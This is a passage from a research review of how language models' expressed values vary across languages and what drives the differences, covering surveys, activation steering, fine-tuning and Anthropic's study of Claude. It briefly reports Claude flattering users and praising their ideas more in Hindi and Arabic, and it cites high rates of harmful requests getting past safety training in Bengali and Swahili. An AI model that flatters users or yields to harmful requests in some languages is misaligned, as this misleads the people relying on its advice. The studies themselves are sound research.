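About two-thirds of the classifier's advantage over chance disappeared. A story can be easy to recognise as French because its hero is called Léon, even if it expresses no value that French people hold more strongly than other people do. The remaining third could come from real cultural content, such as food or festivals, or from traces of translation, since the English markers again needed no translation.

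UniVaR's pipeline includes the translation step but doesn't mask names. Names are probably rarer in answers to value questions than in stories, so masking them might change UniVaR's map less. Names can also point to the wrong culture. For example, one of ChatGPT's French answers suggests contacting the police or the FBI, which is an American agency. Cahyawijaya and colleagues use this answer to show that French and German answers share respect for the rule of law.

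The drop to 55.8% can't be applied directly to whole answers, because Feng and colleagues translated each marker on its own and only 6.6% of the stories and reports contained any markers. They also selected phrases for being culturally specific, which favours names. Human raters agreed only moderately with the automated relevance scores. Still, the audit is a good reason to repeat UniVaR's identification test with names masked.

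### Anchoring a map in people's answers

Later work has adopted UniVaR's identification test as a benchmark. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) report in *CALM* that their system identifies the source of answers to WVS questions in 23.3% of cases, against 21.1% for UniVaR, and treat this as evidence of better cultural representation. But the test doesn't use human survey answers, so a system could raise its score by recognising translated Chinese more reliably, without learning anything about what Chinese people value.

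*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) avoids the circularity by building its map from human survey answers. It places respondents from the seventh wave of the WVS in a space of ten basic values, such as security and benevolence, and then locates models in the same space. The separation between groups comes from the human answers, so labelling a model's Chinese and English answers as different systems can't create it. However, the map can show only the values the survey covers.

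Researchers could also compare UniVaR's existing vectors with surveys. They could average the vectors for each language, measure the distances between the averages without first reducing them to two dimensions, and compare those distances with cultural distance, language relatedness and translation quality. The fairest sample would be the 14 languages not used in training, which form 91 pairs, including Finnish and Swedish.

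## Values expressed in answers and conversations

UniVaR translates answers into English before comparing them across languages. Amayuelas and colleagues avoided translation by comparing each text only with other texts that the same model wrote in the same language. They had 11 models from five countries, including GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen-Plus and Mistral-Large, write about 14 social and political topics in 16 languages. They then tested whether the differences between languages follow the WVS.

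### Finding a model's neutral point

Amayuelas and colleagues call each combination of model, language and topic a cell. In each cell, the model wrote ten texts arguing for a position, ten arguing against it and ten in response to a neutral request. On climate change, for example, a prompt might ask for a news article about mitigation that is "supporting", "opposing" or "regarding" environmental policies. The researchers then located the neutral texts between the other two groups:

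1. Convert the 30 texts into vectors with an embedding model.
2. Fit a classifier that separates the texts for the position from those against it. It gives each vector *x* a score $s(x)=2\sigma(x\cdot\beta)-1$, where $\beta$ is the direction that best separates the two sides and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
3. Apply the classifier to the ten neutral texts. A score near 1 means that a text resembles the arguments in favour, and a score near −1 means that it resembles the arguments against.
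4. Repeat this with two other embedding models, put the three sets of scores on the same scale and average them.

The average is the cell's *neutral point*. Three people rated neutral texts in English, Spanish, Greek and Russian without seeing the scores. Averaged by topic, their ratings correlated with the scores at 0.51 to 0.77, so the measure captures something readers also notice.

This design has a drawback for studying culture, because the neutral point is relative to the model's own arguments on each side. If a model's arguments for and against gender policies are both more conservative in Arabic than in English, its neutral Arabic text could also be more conservative and still fall halfway between them. The neutral point would miss this difference, which a survey would detect.

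### How much depends on the language

The researchers estimated how much of the variation in scores comes from each source:

| Source | Share of all variation |
|---|---|
| Differences between texts within a cell | 88.0% |
| Language, including its interaction with topic | 7.4% |
| Topic | 3.1% |
| Model, including its interactions | 1.4% |

The last three rows make up the systematic part, about 12% of the total. Language accounts for 62% of this part and the choice of model for 12%. Most of the language effect depends on the topic, so no language has the same effect on every topic. For example, the Chinese and Portuguese neutral points are 1.2 units apart on public transport, but the gap shrinks or reverses on most other topics.

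The 88% within cells comes mainly from the wording of the prompts, and it hardly changed when the researchers removed the randomness from text generation. Comparing one answer in Thai with one in English therefore gives almost no information about how a model's position depends on language. The averages are much more reliable. When the researchers split each cell's neutral texts into random halves, the two resulting language-by-topic tables, averaged over all models, correlated at 0.87.

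The models also share the pattern. The average of ten models predicts the eleventh with a correlation of 0.61, or about 0.9 after correcting for noise, so one developer's choices are unlikely to explain the language effect. But this agreement doesn't favour culture over data volume as the explanation, since all the models probably learned from similar web text.

All 11 models also received the same translated prompts, so a poorly translated Swahili phrase would affect them all similarly. To estimate this effect, Amayuelas and colleagues swapped near-synonyms such as "about" and "regarding" within a language. This moved the neutral point by 0.163, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model. Wording could therefore explain much of the language effect, though probably not all of it.

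### No clear match with surveys or language families

For 11 of the topics, Amayuelas and colleagues found 4 to 23 relevant WVS questions each. They converted the answers into one score per language, weighting each country by its number of native speakers, and correlated these scores with the neutral points. No topic showed a significant correlation after correction for the 11 tests.

They detected no match, but they warn that the test has little power with 16 languages, so one may still exist. If only one of the 11 topics had a real connection, the correction for multiple tests would raise the correlation needed for significance from about 0.50 to about 0.67. A topic with a true correlation of 0.4 would exceed that only about 8% of the time. The test could therefore easily miss a link as modest as the one between country vectors and survey distances.

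If culture drove the effect of language, that effect should be larger for topics that involve values than for technical ones. Language does explain the most variation for democracy (11.4%) and gender (11.2%), and the least for renewable energy (2.8%). But the averages for the two predefined classes of topics were 8.1% and 7.1%, which is not a significant difference.

They also grouped languages with similar neutral points and compared the groups with the political scientist Samuel Huntington's division of the world into civilizations, such as Western, Orthodox, Islamic and Sinic. On an index where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match, the median over 330 versions of the analysis was 0.03. The most similar pairs of languages were Spanish and Russian, German and Portuguese, Hindi and Swahili, and Greek and Chinese.

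Those pairs don't seem to follow language families either. Amayuelas and colleagues did not test relatedness, but their published averages allow a rough check. Eight of the 16 languages are Indo-European, and the other eight each belong to a different family. Over the 14 topics, the neutral points of Indo-European pairs have an average correlation of −0.02, compared with −0.08 for all other pairs. (Both figures are slightly negative because the neutral points are measured from the average over all languages.) The correlation is 0.37 between Spanish and Portuguese, about 0 between Spanish and French, and −0.21 between English and German.

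This differs from the concept vectors of Xu and colleagues, which were clearly similar across related languages once the languages were grouped by data volume. A model may represent fairness similarly in related languages without taking similar positions on immigration in them. Nobody has yet tested whether the neutral points follow data volume.

### Survey answers in different languages

A more direct approach is to give models the survey questions themselves. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) asked ten models 63 questions from the WVS and Hofstede's survey in 11 languages, with and without an instruction to answer from a particular culture's perspective. The answers changed with the language, but in every language they leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Models from different countries behaved alike, giving fairly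 neutral answers on most subjects and progressive ones on some, such as social tolerance.

Naming a culture moved the models' answers closer to those of its people than switching to its language did. Doing both worked no better than naming the culture in English. This agrees with the evidence from inside models that language is a weaker cue than a country's name. Native speakers corrected the translated questions, so bad translation is a less likely explanation here than in many other studies.

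The preprint *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) describes earlier studies with similar results. Arora and colleagues found that older encoders expressed different values in different languages, but that the differences did not match surveys. Kharchenko and colleagues asked five newer models for advice in 35 languages. Only GPT-4o's answers correlated significantly with human ones, and only for individualism in high-resource languages. This is one positive result among many tests, but if it holds up, culture might show in a model's answers only where the model has enough text to learn it from.

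The main evidence on the other side comes from *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*. It compares eight models with WVS respondents in ten countries and scores how closely their answers match, where 1 means identical. Prompting in the country's language brought the answers closer in more than 82% of 240 cases. The table shows the average over the eight models.

| Prompt | Match with China | Match with Germany |
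|---|---|---|
| English | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| The country's language | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| English, answering as a person from the country | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| The country's language, answering as a person from the country | 0.86 | 0.88 |

In this study, language worked as well as a persona, and the two together worked better than either alone. The disagreement with Rigouts Terryn and Bulté may be partly due to the form of the answers. They had models choose one option, while this study had each model give a percentage for every option. That format resembles a forecast of public opinion, so it may measure a model's information about Chinese people more than the values it would itself apply.

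The gains from switching language are also small. Answers to English prompts from DeepSeek-R1, one of the models, scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.79 for Egypt, and a shift of two or three hundredths would not close that gap. Even if answers in each language move towards the matching country, the distances between languages may not come to resemble the distances between countries.

Evidence from newer models is inconclusive. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models on 101 questions derived from the WVS. Mentioning a country often changed the answers substantially, but didn't always move them closer to those of the country's population.

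Outdated stereotypes may be one reason models' answers differ from survey results. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) finds that models give Japanese users more collectivist advice than Japan's latest WVS answers suggest. It attributes this to English-language media, which still portray Japan as hierarchical and group-oriented, although the survey shows the country modernising and becoming more secular. A model could therefore accurately learn how texts portray Japan and still fail to match the survey.

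### When two cultural yardsticks disagree

The choice of cultural measure could also explain why a study finds no correlation with culture. Bhatt and Diaz (2024), in *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models*, compared the same model outputs with both Hofstede's dimensions and the WVS. They had six models write children's stories and explain topics such as elections for readers of 193 nationalities. All the prompts were in English, so the study varied nationality but not language.

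For each country, they ranked the others by how much wording their texts shared with its own, and again by how similar their cultural values were. The correlations between the two rankings were mostly slightly positive when values were measured with Hofstede's six dimensions, and mostly slightly negative when they were measured with 249 World Values Survey questions.

The correlations for Hofstede's dimensions and the WVS have opposite signs, but the paper is unclear about what the signs mean. Its main text describes a correlation with cultural distance, while a figure caption describes one with cultural closeness. If the caption is right, countries that are close on Hofstede's dimensions had slightly more similar texts, and countries that are close on the WVS had slightly less similar ones. If the main text is right, the reverse is true.

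The disagreement may come partly from the samples, since Hofstede's data covered 94 countries and the WVS data 64. The similarity measure is also poorly suited to values because it counts shared words and phrases, and some of the words that distinguished the stories were names, such as Raj for India and Oliver for Britain.

The reversal still matters for studies of concept vectors, because a weak correlation with one survey is poor evidence for the culture hypothesis unless it also appears with the other. Researchers could protect against this by choosing the survey and questions before they compute any distances.

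### Post-training as a rival explanation

A model's country of origin doesn't explain the shared lean towards a few countries. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people from both countries. It used a questionnaire on moral concerns such as care, loyalty and authority, and 19 WVS questions about whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and the death penalty can be justified.

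American and Chinese models both answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the WVS questions, the average cosine similarity between a model's answers and a person's was about 0.30 higher for Americans than for Chinese people, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models. The gap appeared even though the researchers compared each group with answers to prompts in its own language. In a further analysis, prompting in the language that matched a person's nationality raised the similarity by only about 0.04, and giving the model a matching persona had a similar effect.

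Haslett and colleagues suggest three possible causes:

- The web contains more English than any other language.
- Chinese developers may train on the outputs of American models.
- Post-training teaches models to be harmless, which may push them towards American answers about care.

The study can't separate these causes, because it tested only finished models.

Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, compared models before and after post-training. They wrote 1,320 questions that name no place, such as what values shape family life, and told the model to choose one. They first put the questions to eight post-trained models in 24 languages. Most answers were about a country where the prompt's language is official. When models chose another country, Japan was the most common choice or tied for it in six of the eight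 models, and the United States was the most common in the other two.

They then repeated the questions in English with open models at different stages of training. The table shows how evenly the models spread their answers over countries, where 1 is perfectly even. Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training here, teaches a model to imitate example answers.

| Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | Final version |
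|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| OLMo-2 32B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| OLMo-3 7B Think | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

The concentration on Japan and the United States mostly appeared during supervised fine-tuning, and later stages did little to reduce it. In seven of eight other models, the final version also spread its answers less evenly than the pretrained one. This is good evidence that post-training can create a cultural default that pretraining did not. But a model that chooses Japan as an example doesn't necessarily express Japanese values. The comparison also covers only English, so it can't show whether post-training makes the values expressed in different languages more alike.

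In the same study, the number of different countries that models mentioned in a language correlated at 0.84 with that language's share of Common Crawl, a proxy for training data volume. In English, 31% of the references were to countries where the language is official, compared with 83% in Assamese. Models prompted in a low-resource language thus draw more of their examples from countries where that language is official. Yet their survey answers in those languages don't reliably match the answers of people who live there, so prompting in a language can make a model mention a country more often without making it express that country's values.

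*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compares seven model families before and after post-training and finds that this stage also shapes which countries a model favours. In Qwen, the spread in favourability between countries grew from 3.9 to 30.3 percentage points. Models from all three Western developers became less favourable to China, while those from three of the four Chinese developers became more favourable. Five of the seven post-trained models favoured China more in Chinese than in English, but the study could not distinguish this from a trend that already existed before post-training.

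These results are compatible with those of Haslett and colleagues, because a Chinese model can favour China in a dispute between countries and still judge divorce more as Americans do. Together, the two sets of results make it risky to assume that post-training always moves models towards American values, since the direction depends on the developer and the subject.

The American default isn't universal either. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) measures how often a model changes its answer to a subjective question when users mention where they are from. Qwen-32B and Gemma-31B changed their answers most often for users from the United States, and Gemini-3.1 did so most often for users from China. By contrast, Arif and colleagues found that activations moved least when a prompt named the United States. Qwen-32B and Gemma-31B may change their answers most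 for Americans because their usual answers to these questions are not very American, or because they have a strong stereotype of what Americans want to hear.

Comparisons of models before and after post-training would be more useful for studying the geometry of values if they covered many languages. If survey distances predicted the pattern across languages before post-training but not after, post-training would have hidden a cultural signal. If they predicted it at neither stage, the signal was probably weak to begin with.

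### Claude's values in 20 languages

Surveys and set topics are unlike most real use of a chat model. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* examined 309,815 conversations in which people had asked Claude, the company's own model, for help with something subjective, such as whether to take a new job. The sample included about 5,000 conversations for each combination of three Claude versions and the 20 languages people use most with Claude.

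Claude itself labelled each conversation for the presence of 339 values, such as honesty, encouragement and accuracy. The researchers then combined values that tend to occur together into four axes. The first axis, for example, runs from accommodating a user's preferences to reducing harm. The table shows the languages that Anthropic names as furthest towards each end.

| Axis | First end | Second end |
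|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Arabic | English |
| Warmth or rigour | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Depth or brevity | English | Arabic |
| Candour or execution | Dutch | Indonesian |

"Execution" here means a polished, confident answer that focuses on results. Languages differed most on the second and fourth axes. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude was more likely to use polite language and humour and to praise a person's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Someone who asks in Hindi for feedback on a business plan might therefore end up more confident than someone who asks in Russian.

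The four axes capture only 15% of the variation in Claude's values, so languages could also differ in ways the axes leave out. A language's position is an average over very different conversations, so a single answer would be a poor guide to that position, as with the neutral points.

Anthropic controlled for the task, the topic and the values users expressed. This matters because people may use Claude for different things in different languages. If more Arabic speakers asked about family troubles and more English speakers about software, Claude would sound warmer in Arabic for that reason alone. But controlling for users' values also removes some of the effect of culture. If Hindi speakers write more warmly and Claude responds in kind, that warmth doesn't count towards the measured difference between languages.

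The labels are a weaker part of the study because Claude may count an ordinary polite phrase in Arabic as a sign of warmth when a native speaker would hardly notice it. Having native speakers label a sample of conversations in each language would show how large this problem is.

Anthropic says it does not know which properties of its training data cause the differences. It suggests that training Claude to express consistent values may work better in languages with more data. If so, the differences would depend on data volume and post-training together. The kind of text could matter too, for example if professional writing makes up more of the data in some languages. The three versions of Claude also differed on the warmth axis, with Sonnet 4.6 leaning towards warmth and Opus 4.6 towards rigour. Since the versions reflect different fine-tuning decisions, post-training can probably shift Claude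 along the same axis that a change of language does.

### The extremes on the three yardsticks

The languages at the two ends of the warmth axis can illustrate what each hypothesis predicts, but they can't test those predictions. With only four languages, a measure unrelated to Claude's values would still have a one-in-three chance of pairing Hindi with Arabic and English with Russian. The comparison also ignores the other 16 languages.

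Language relatedness does not explain differences in Claude's warmth well. Hindi, English and Russian are all Indo-European, while Arabic is Afro-Asiatic. If warmth followed relatedness, Claude's warmth in Hindi should be closer to its warmth in English and Russian than to its warmth in Arabic.

*Data volume* fits better. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues list English and Russian among the higher-resource languages, and the web has much less text in Hindi or Arabic. But they list Chinese too, which Anthropic does not name at the rigour end. The amount of web text in each language may also differ from the amount in Claude's training data.

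*Culture* partly fits the pattern. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* shows that people in Egypt, Jordan and Libya give WVS answers similar to one another's and quite different from Americans', which agrees with the distance between Arabic and English. But Russia is towards the survival end of the Inglehart–Welzel map and the United States towards self-expression, far from Russia, so if culture explained the axis, Russian and English would not be at the same end. The survey's scales also match this axis poorly, because they cover religion, trust and tolerance rather than how much encouragement people expect when they ask for advice.

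## What each answer would mean for culturally aware alignment

Claude tends to be warmer in Hindi and more critical in Russian, and Anthropic says it isn't yet sure how much of this variation is desirable. The cause matters because a gap caused by a lack of training text needs a different remedy from one that reflects what Hindi speakers value.

### If the geometry follows data volume

If the Swahili vector for fairness differs from the English one mainly because the model was trained on little Swahili text, the difference is a defect. A developer who mistook it for a cultural difference might leave it uncorrected out of respect, and Swahili speakers would get a worse model.

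*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), for example, measures how often harmful requests get past the safety training of Llama-3.1-8B. On one test set, about 40% succeeded in Bengali and 49% in Swahili. We have no reason to think that Swahili speakers want more help with harmful projects, so the high success rate is a defect on any view of culture. Further training aimed at the pathways that languages share reduced these rates, and languages with less data improved most.

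The first remedy is more text and a more even mix of languages. The 2024 comparison of LLaMA2 and BLOOMZ also suggested this, since value concepts carried over better in the model with more balanced training data. But the kind of text matters too. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, used a language model to label 5.6 million samples from public datasets for cultural content, such as festivals, social customs or opinions on national politics.

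| Training stage | Dataset | Samples with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX | 65% |
| Instruction tuning | Dolci Instruct | 12% |
| Preference training | UltraFeedback | 18% |
| Training in reasoning | OpenThoughts | 0.8% |

The method exaggerates the decline in cultural content after pretraining. It labels whole documents for pretraining but only prompts for the later stages, and a long document has more chances to mention something cultural, such as a festival. Much of the remaining decline comes from the large share of mathematics in the later stages. But cultural content also fell within single subjects. In the arts and humanities, it fell from 88% in pretraining to 49% in instruction tuning and 36% in preference training.

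Sahu and colleagues also found that adding languages to a dataset widened the range of places it covered but soon stopped raising the share of cultural content. That share depended more on who wrote the data. It was 68% in the Aya dataset, which a large multilingual community wrote by hand. A developer who translates English instructions into Swahili therefore gets more Swahili text but little from Swahili speakers.

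Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, tested four ways of training a model to represent all languages alike, using a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. They used general knowledge questions, which have the same answer everywhere, and questions about everyday life whose answers depend on the country. They removed the country's name from the second set, so the language was the only clue to which country was meant.

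All four methods improved general knowledge on average but made local answers worse. A model changed in this way might, for example, give 911 as the emergency number in every language. Making the middle-layer activations of translated sentences more similar gave the largest gain in general knowledge, 2.3 percentage points. Training the model to carry its English abilities into each language raised general knowledge scores by 1.9 points but lowered scores on local questions by 3.4 points.

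Some of the loss may come from the training examples, which were translated from English. Han and colleagues reduced the loss by steering the middle layers for shared knowledge and deeper layers for local knowledge, but could not eliminate it. Their questions concern facts and customs, not values, but the same training could also erase real differences in values. Even if data volume explains most of the gap between English and Swahili, adding Swahili text is therefore safer than forcing the model to represent the two languages alike.

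### If the geometry follows language relatedness

If language relatedness shapes the geometry, a developer who trains a model on Finnish judgements about fairness will shift its Hungarian answers more than its Swedish ones, although Finns' values are closer to those of Swedes. The model's Hungarian answers would then reflect the values of Finns, who share little with Hungarians besides a distantly related language. The developer would need separate data from Hungarian speakers and would have to retest the model in Hungarian after each round of Finnish training.

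Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of such transfer in *MET*. They adapted moral dilemmas to English, Spanish, Chinese, Korean, Hindi and Malay, and native speakers checked the results. Each dilemma has characters whose stated values determine the right answer. In one, a fire chief has taken wood from felled trees for personal use. The model must say whether punishing him is acceptable to someone who values both public ethics and forgiveness, and the correct answer is that it is ambiguous.

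They trained Qwen3-4B on moral reasoning in one language at a time and tested it in all six:

- Korean training raised the Hindi score by 2.1 points, and Hindi training raised the Korean score by the same amount.
- English, Spanish and Malay also helped one another.
- Chinese training raised the Korean score by only 0.8 points, and Korean training lowered the Chinese score by 0.4.
- Training in English or Chinese lowered the score in that same language, while training in some other language raised it.

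Lee and colleagues conclude that transfer follows linguistic similarity rather than culture, citing the Confucian tradition that China and Korea share. The last result also suggests that a data-rich language isn't always the best one to train in.

The evidence for linguistic similarity is weak, however. Korean and Hindi belong to different families and are counted as similar because both put the verb last. The researchers attribute the poor transfer to and from Chinese to its different script, but Korean and Hindi don't share a script either. The effects are also small. Each language has about 1,540 test items, so a score near 60% has a standard error of roughly 1.2 points, and the Chinese–Korean results could easily be noise.

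The test also measures how well a model reasons from values supplied in the prompt. It can't show whether Korean training makes a model express Korean values when it answers Hindi users.

*When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) suggests a more practical way to predict transfer. It tests how well examples in one language, placed in the prompt rather than used for training, help a model with tasks in another. Success correlated much more strongly with how close the two languages were in the model's activations than with their linguistic similarity. A developer can measure that closeness without knowing what causes it.

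Values can also spread beyond a language family. Xu and colleagues found that vectors computed from Chinese dilemmas also steered models in Arabic, Spanish and Russian, and that how well steering worked depended more on the model than on the language. The 12 values they studied are the Chinese government's official core socialist values. A company that trained a model to support these values for users in China could therefore also change the model's advice in Spanish, and should check for this before release.

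### If the geometry follows culture

If the vectors for Arabic and Indonesian are close because most speakers of both are Muslim, then the language of a prompt is evidence about the user. A developer could use that evidence to set a default for users who say nothing else about themselves. But Coptic Christians in Cairo also write in Arabic, and Balinese Hindus in Indonesian. The default would be wrong for them most often on religious questions, where mistakes matter most. Anything users say about themselves should override the default, and the developer should test separately how well the model serves minorities.

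Researchers have tried to adapt models to cultures by steering their activations. Dang and Masud (2026), in *Cultural Value Alignment Via Latent Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, introduced one such method, and Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, extended it. The method has four steps:

1. Turn the ten survey questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map into 600 English dilemmas with two options. In one, a company considers replacing religious holidays with elective ones.
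2. From half of the dilemmas, compute a concept vector *v* for each axis, one pointing from traditional to secular and the other from survival to self-expression.
3. Add a multiple of the vector to the model's activations, $h'=h+\alpha v$, in four layers while it answers the other dilemmas.
4. Convert the probabilities of the two options into a position on the map, and compare it with the survey position of Denmark, India, Mexico or Vietnam.

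Steering combined with a prompt about the country brought the models significantly closer to the survey in 11 of 12 cases (three small models, each tested on four countries). But the prompt listed the country's typical answers to the same ten questions, so the models could partly copy them.

The two axes were also hard to move separately. Dang and colleagues divided the unintended movement along one axis by the intended movement along the other, and got ratios of 0.72 to 0.81 for steering alone and 0.53 to 0.74 with the prompt. They point out that the axes also correlate across countries, at 0.474. But that correlation means a country one standard deviation higher on one axis is on average only 0.47 standard deviations higher on the other, so the axes seem more tightly linked in the models than in real societies.

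This matters for countries that are high on one axis and low on the other. Suppose each vector moves its own axis by 1 and the other by 0.75, and their effects add up. To move only the first axis by 1, a developer needs amounts *a* and *b* of the two vectors such that

$$a+0.75\,b=1,\qquad 0.75\,a+b=0$$

The solution is *a* ≈ 2.29 and *b* ≈ −1.71, which is four times as much steering in total as would be needed if the axes were independent. Steering that strong may not work, because in the experiments the effect levelled off once $\alpha$ reached about 0.5 to 0.6.

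Steering also made the models less accurate on general knowledge questions. With a vector computed under the country prompt, accuracy on 1,000 test questions fell from 60.8% to 53.0% in Gemma, from 73.4% to 70.4% in Qwen and from 58.5% to 56.7% in Llama. The prompt alone accounts for more than half of Gemma's drop. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) uses directions for languages instead of values to help a model recall cultural facts, and reports that this approach also has limits as a stand-alone solution.

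Fine-tuning is the main alternative. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, trained a separate small add-on, called an adapter, for each of ten cultures, such as Korean, Turkish and Arab (represented by Iraq and Jordan). They then tested every adapter on recognising offensive texts from every culture. If the adapters had learned distinct cultures, the Korean one should do best on Korean texts. With $M_{ij}$ as the score of adapter *i* on texts from culture *j*, their measure of distinctiveness is

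$$D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{M_{ii}}{\max_j M_{ji}}$$

The measure reaches 1 if no adapter does better than a culture's own. The study compared training on WVS answers alone, on those answers plus short scenarios about social norms, and on both plus Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Survey | Survey and scenarios | Survey, scenarios and Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
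| Gemma-2-9B | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that narratives preserve distinctiveness better than survey data alone. Adding the scenarios to the survey data helped in all three models, but adding Wikipedia as well removed the gain or made things worse. The measure is also flawed, because ten identical adapters would score a perfect 1, so Qwen's high scores may only mean that the training hardly changed it.

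Only Llama gains a large practical benefit from adding scenarios to the survey data. Its score for recognising offensive texts rose from 29.6 to 40.9, while the other two models' scores changed by less than a point. Llama's general knowledge score also rose from 42.8 to 50.4, compared with 45.4 before any adaptation. Adding scenarios is therefore the better choice so far, but the evidence is thin.

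With either method, a developer should judge the result by the model's answers, not its geometry, because Arif and colleagues found that the two do not always match.

### If several causes act together

Hindi and Urdu have nearly the same everyday grammar but different scripts. Most Hindi speakers live in India and are Hindu, most Urdu speakers are Muslim, and the web has more text in Hindi than in Urdu. A gap between a model's fairness vectors for the two languages could come from data volume, script or values.

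Adding Urdu text is the sensible first step because it helps whatever the cause. If the gap then closes for every concept, including non-moral ones such as temperature, it was probably a defect. If it closes for temperature but not for fairness, a difference in values becomes a more likely explanation, and the developer has a reason to ask Urdu speakers whether the model represents fairness as they understand it.

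The results of Lee and colleagues also support collecting data in each language over relying on transfer. Training in Korean raised the Korean score by 9.8 points, while training in Hindi raised it by 2.1. When they trained three models on all six languages equally, Korean, Hindi and Malay gained 3.5 to 5.3 points on average, and the three languages with more data gained 2.4 to 3.5.

### If post-training dominates

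If post-training is why even Chinese models answered more like Americans in the tests by Haslett and colleagues, adding more Chinese web text won't change much. The developer would need to review the example answers, the instructions to human raters and any written principles used in training.

Anthropic trains Claude with a *constitution*, a written set of principles that the model uses to evaluate and revise its answers. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 a set of 55 WVS questions on which countries disagree most, and compared its answers with averages from 90 countries. Claude's answers correlated most with the averages for Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84), and least with Libya's (0.28). The United States came 14th, at 0.77. On most questions, Claude's answer was more extreme than any country's average.

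Pourdavood also rewrote the questions as requests for advice. In one, a parent from a traditional family asks what to do after their 19-year-old son comes out as gay. Claude received each request once without a country and once with each of 12 countries, named in a sentence like "I'm writing to you from Egypt". Naming a country changed how Claude presented its advice but had no measurable effect on the values behind it. Claude itself coded the advice, but a human coder who checked 40 answers agreed closely with its coding.

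This is good evidence that Claude's values, at least in English, stay the same when a user mentions a country. It is weaker evidence about the constitution's effect on those values, because the study didn't test a version of Claude trained without one, and earlier studies placed GPT models, which learned from human ratings instead, near the same countries. The study also describes the constitution from a 2022 paper, so its findings may not apply to the current constitution.

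The finding about extreme answers is less striking than it sounds, because Claude behaves more like one person than like a population. It gave the same answer every time on 40 of the 47 questions with repeated valid answers. Many people answer 10 out of 10 on whether homosexuality is justifiable, which also puts them beyond every national average.

### Should a model's values depend on the language?

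Even a complete explanation of why value representations differ across languages would not settle how a model should behave in each language. Anthropic says that Claude's constitution names values such as warmth, caution and honesty but doesn't specify how they should vary across languages.

One view is that a model should hold *the same values everywhere*. The best argument for this is equal treatment. A bilingual woman who asks whether to leave a violent husband should not get different advice in Arabic and in English, since her situation and interests are the same. The usual reply is that somebody has to choose the shared values, and the values chosen so far have resembled Northern European opinion. Pourdavood warns that a constitution can entrench the biases of the training data and calls for people from around the world to help write it. That is a good objection to how companies choose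 the values, but it doesn't show that the values should differ between languages.

The case for *adapting to local norms* is that communities have a right to their own ways of living, and that a model with a billion users could reduce the differences between them. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, found signs of this. They collected the morals that people drew from stories in 14 language-culture pairs. GPT-4o and Gemini wrote morals similar to people's, but theirs varied much less between languages and centred on fewer, widely shared values. Human evaluators preferred the models' morals, but this is only partly reassuring, because someone who reads one moral at a time can't see how much variety has disappeared.

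A more serious problem with local adaptation is that people who speak the same language don't all share the same norms. People often ask for advice because they disagree with those around them. If Claude sides with the majority, it tells the gay son's parent what the grandparents have already said.

A compromise is to *adapt only the model's manner*, such as its politeness, directness and choice of examples. Claude did roughly this when users named a country. This approach lets a model speak in a way people find respectful without giving some of them worse advice. But manner and substance are hard to separate. Extra warmth in a Hindi reply, for example, could lead someone to invest savings in a weak business plan. A developer who takes this approach should check that readers in each language reach the same judgement of the plan.

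The best policy probably depends on the kind of question. Answers about emergency numbers or the etiquette of opening presents should vary with the country. A model should be honest about a plan's flaws and refuse to help with violence whatever the language or country. In hard cases where reasonable people disagree, such as divorce or duties to parents, the user's stated values are a better guide than their language or country.

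### Why a survey average is not a moral goal

Many of the studies above score a model by how closely it matches a country's average answers. This is a reasonable test of the information the model has about a country, but a poor target for the model's own values.

A country's average answers may not describe anyone who lives there. If half of a population rates divorce at 1 out of 10 and the other half rates it at 10, the average is 5.5, and a model that answers 5.5 matches no one's view. Dang and Masud turned India's averages into a character called Aarav, who is not very happy, is very proud of his nationality and thinks abortion is rarely justifiable. Each trait comes from real data, but few Indians may have all of them. In the extended study, Dang and colleagues caution against treating country averages as ground truth.

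The survey is also a poor guide to how an assistant should behave, because it asks people what they think of divorce, not how they want an assistant to treat someone who is considering one. A person who disapproves of divorce may still want accurate information about custody. And even if most people in a country want the assistant to condemn divorce, that doesn't make condemning it right.

An alternative is to adapt the model to the individual. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) computes a steering vector for each basic value in a widely used psychological scheme and adds the vectors for the values a particular person holds. This avoids assigning the same opinions to every Indian. But the model first has to learn the person's values, and users may then hear only what they already believe. The model would still need some fixed limits, because some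 users want help harming others.
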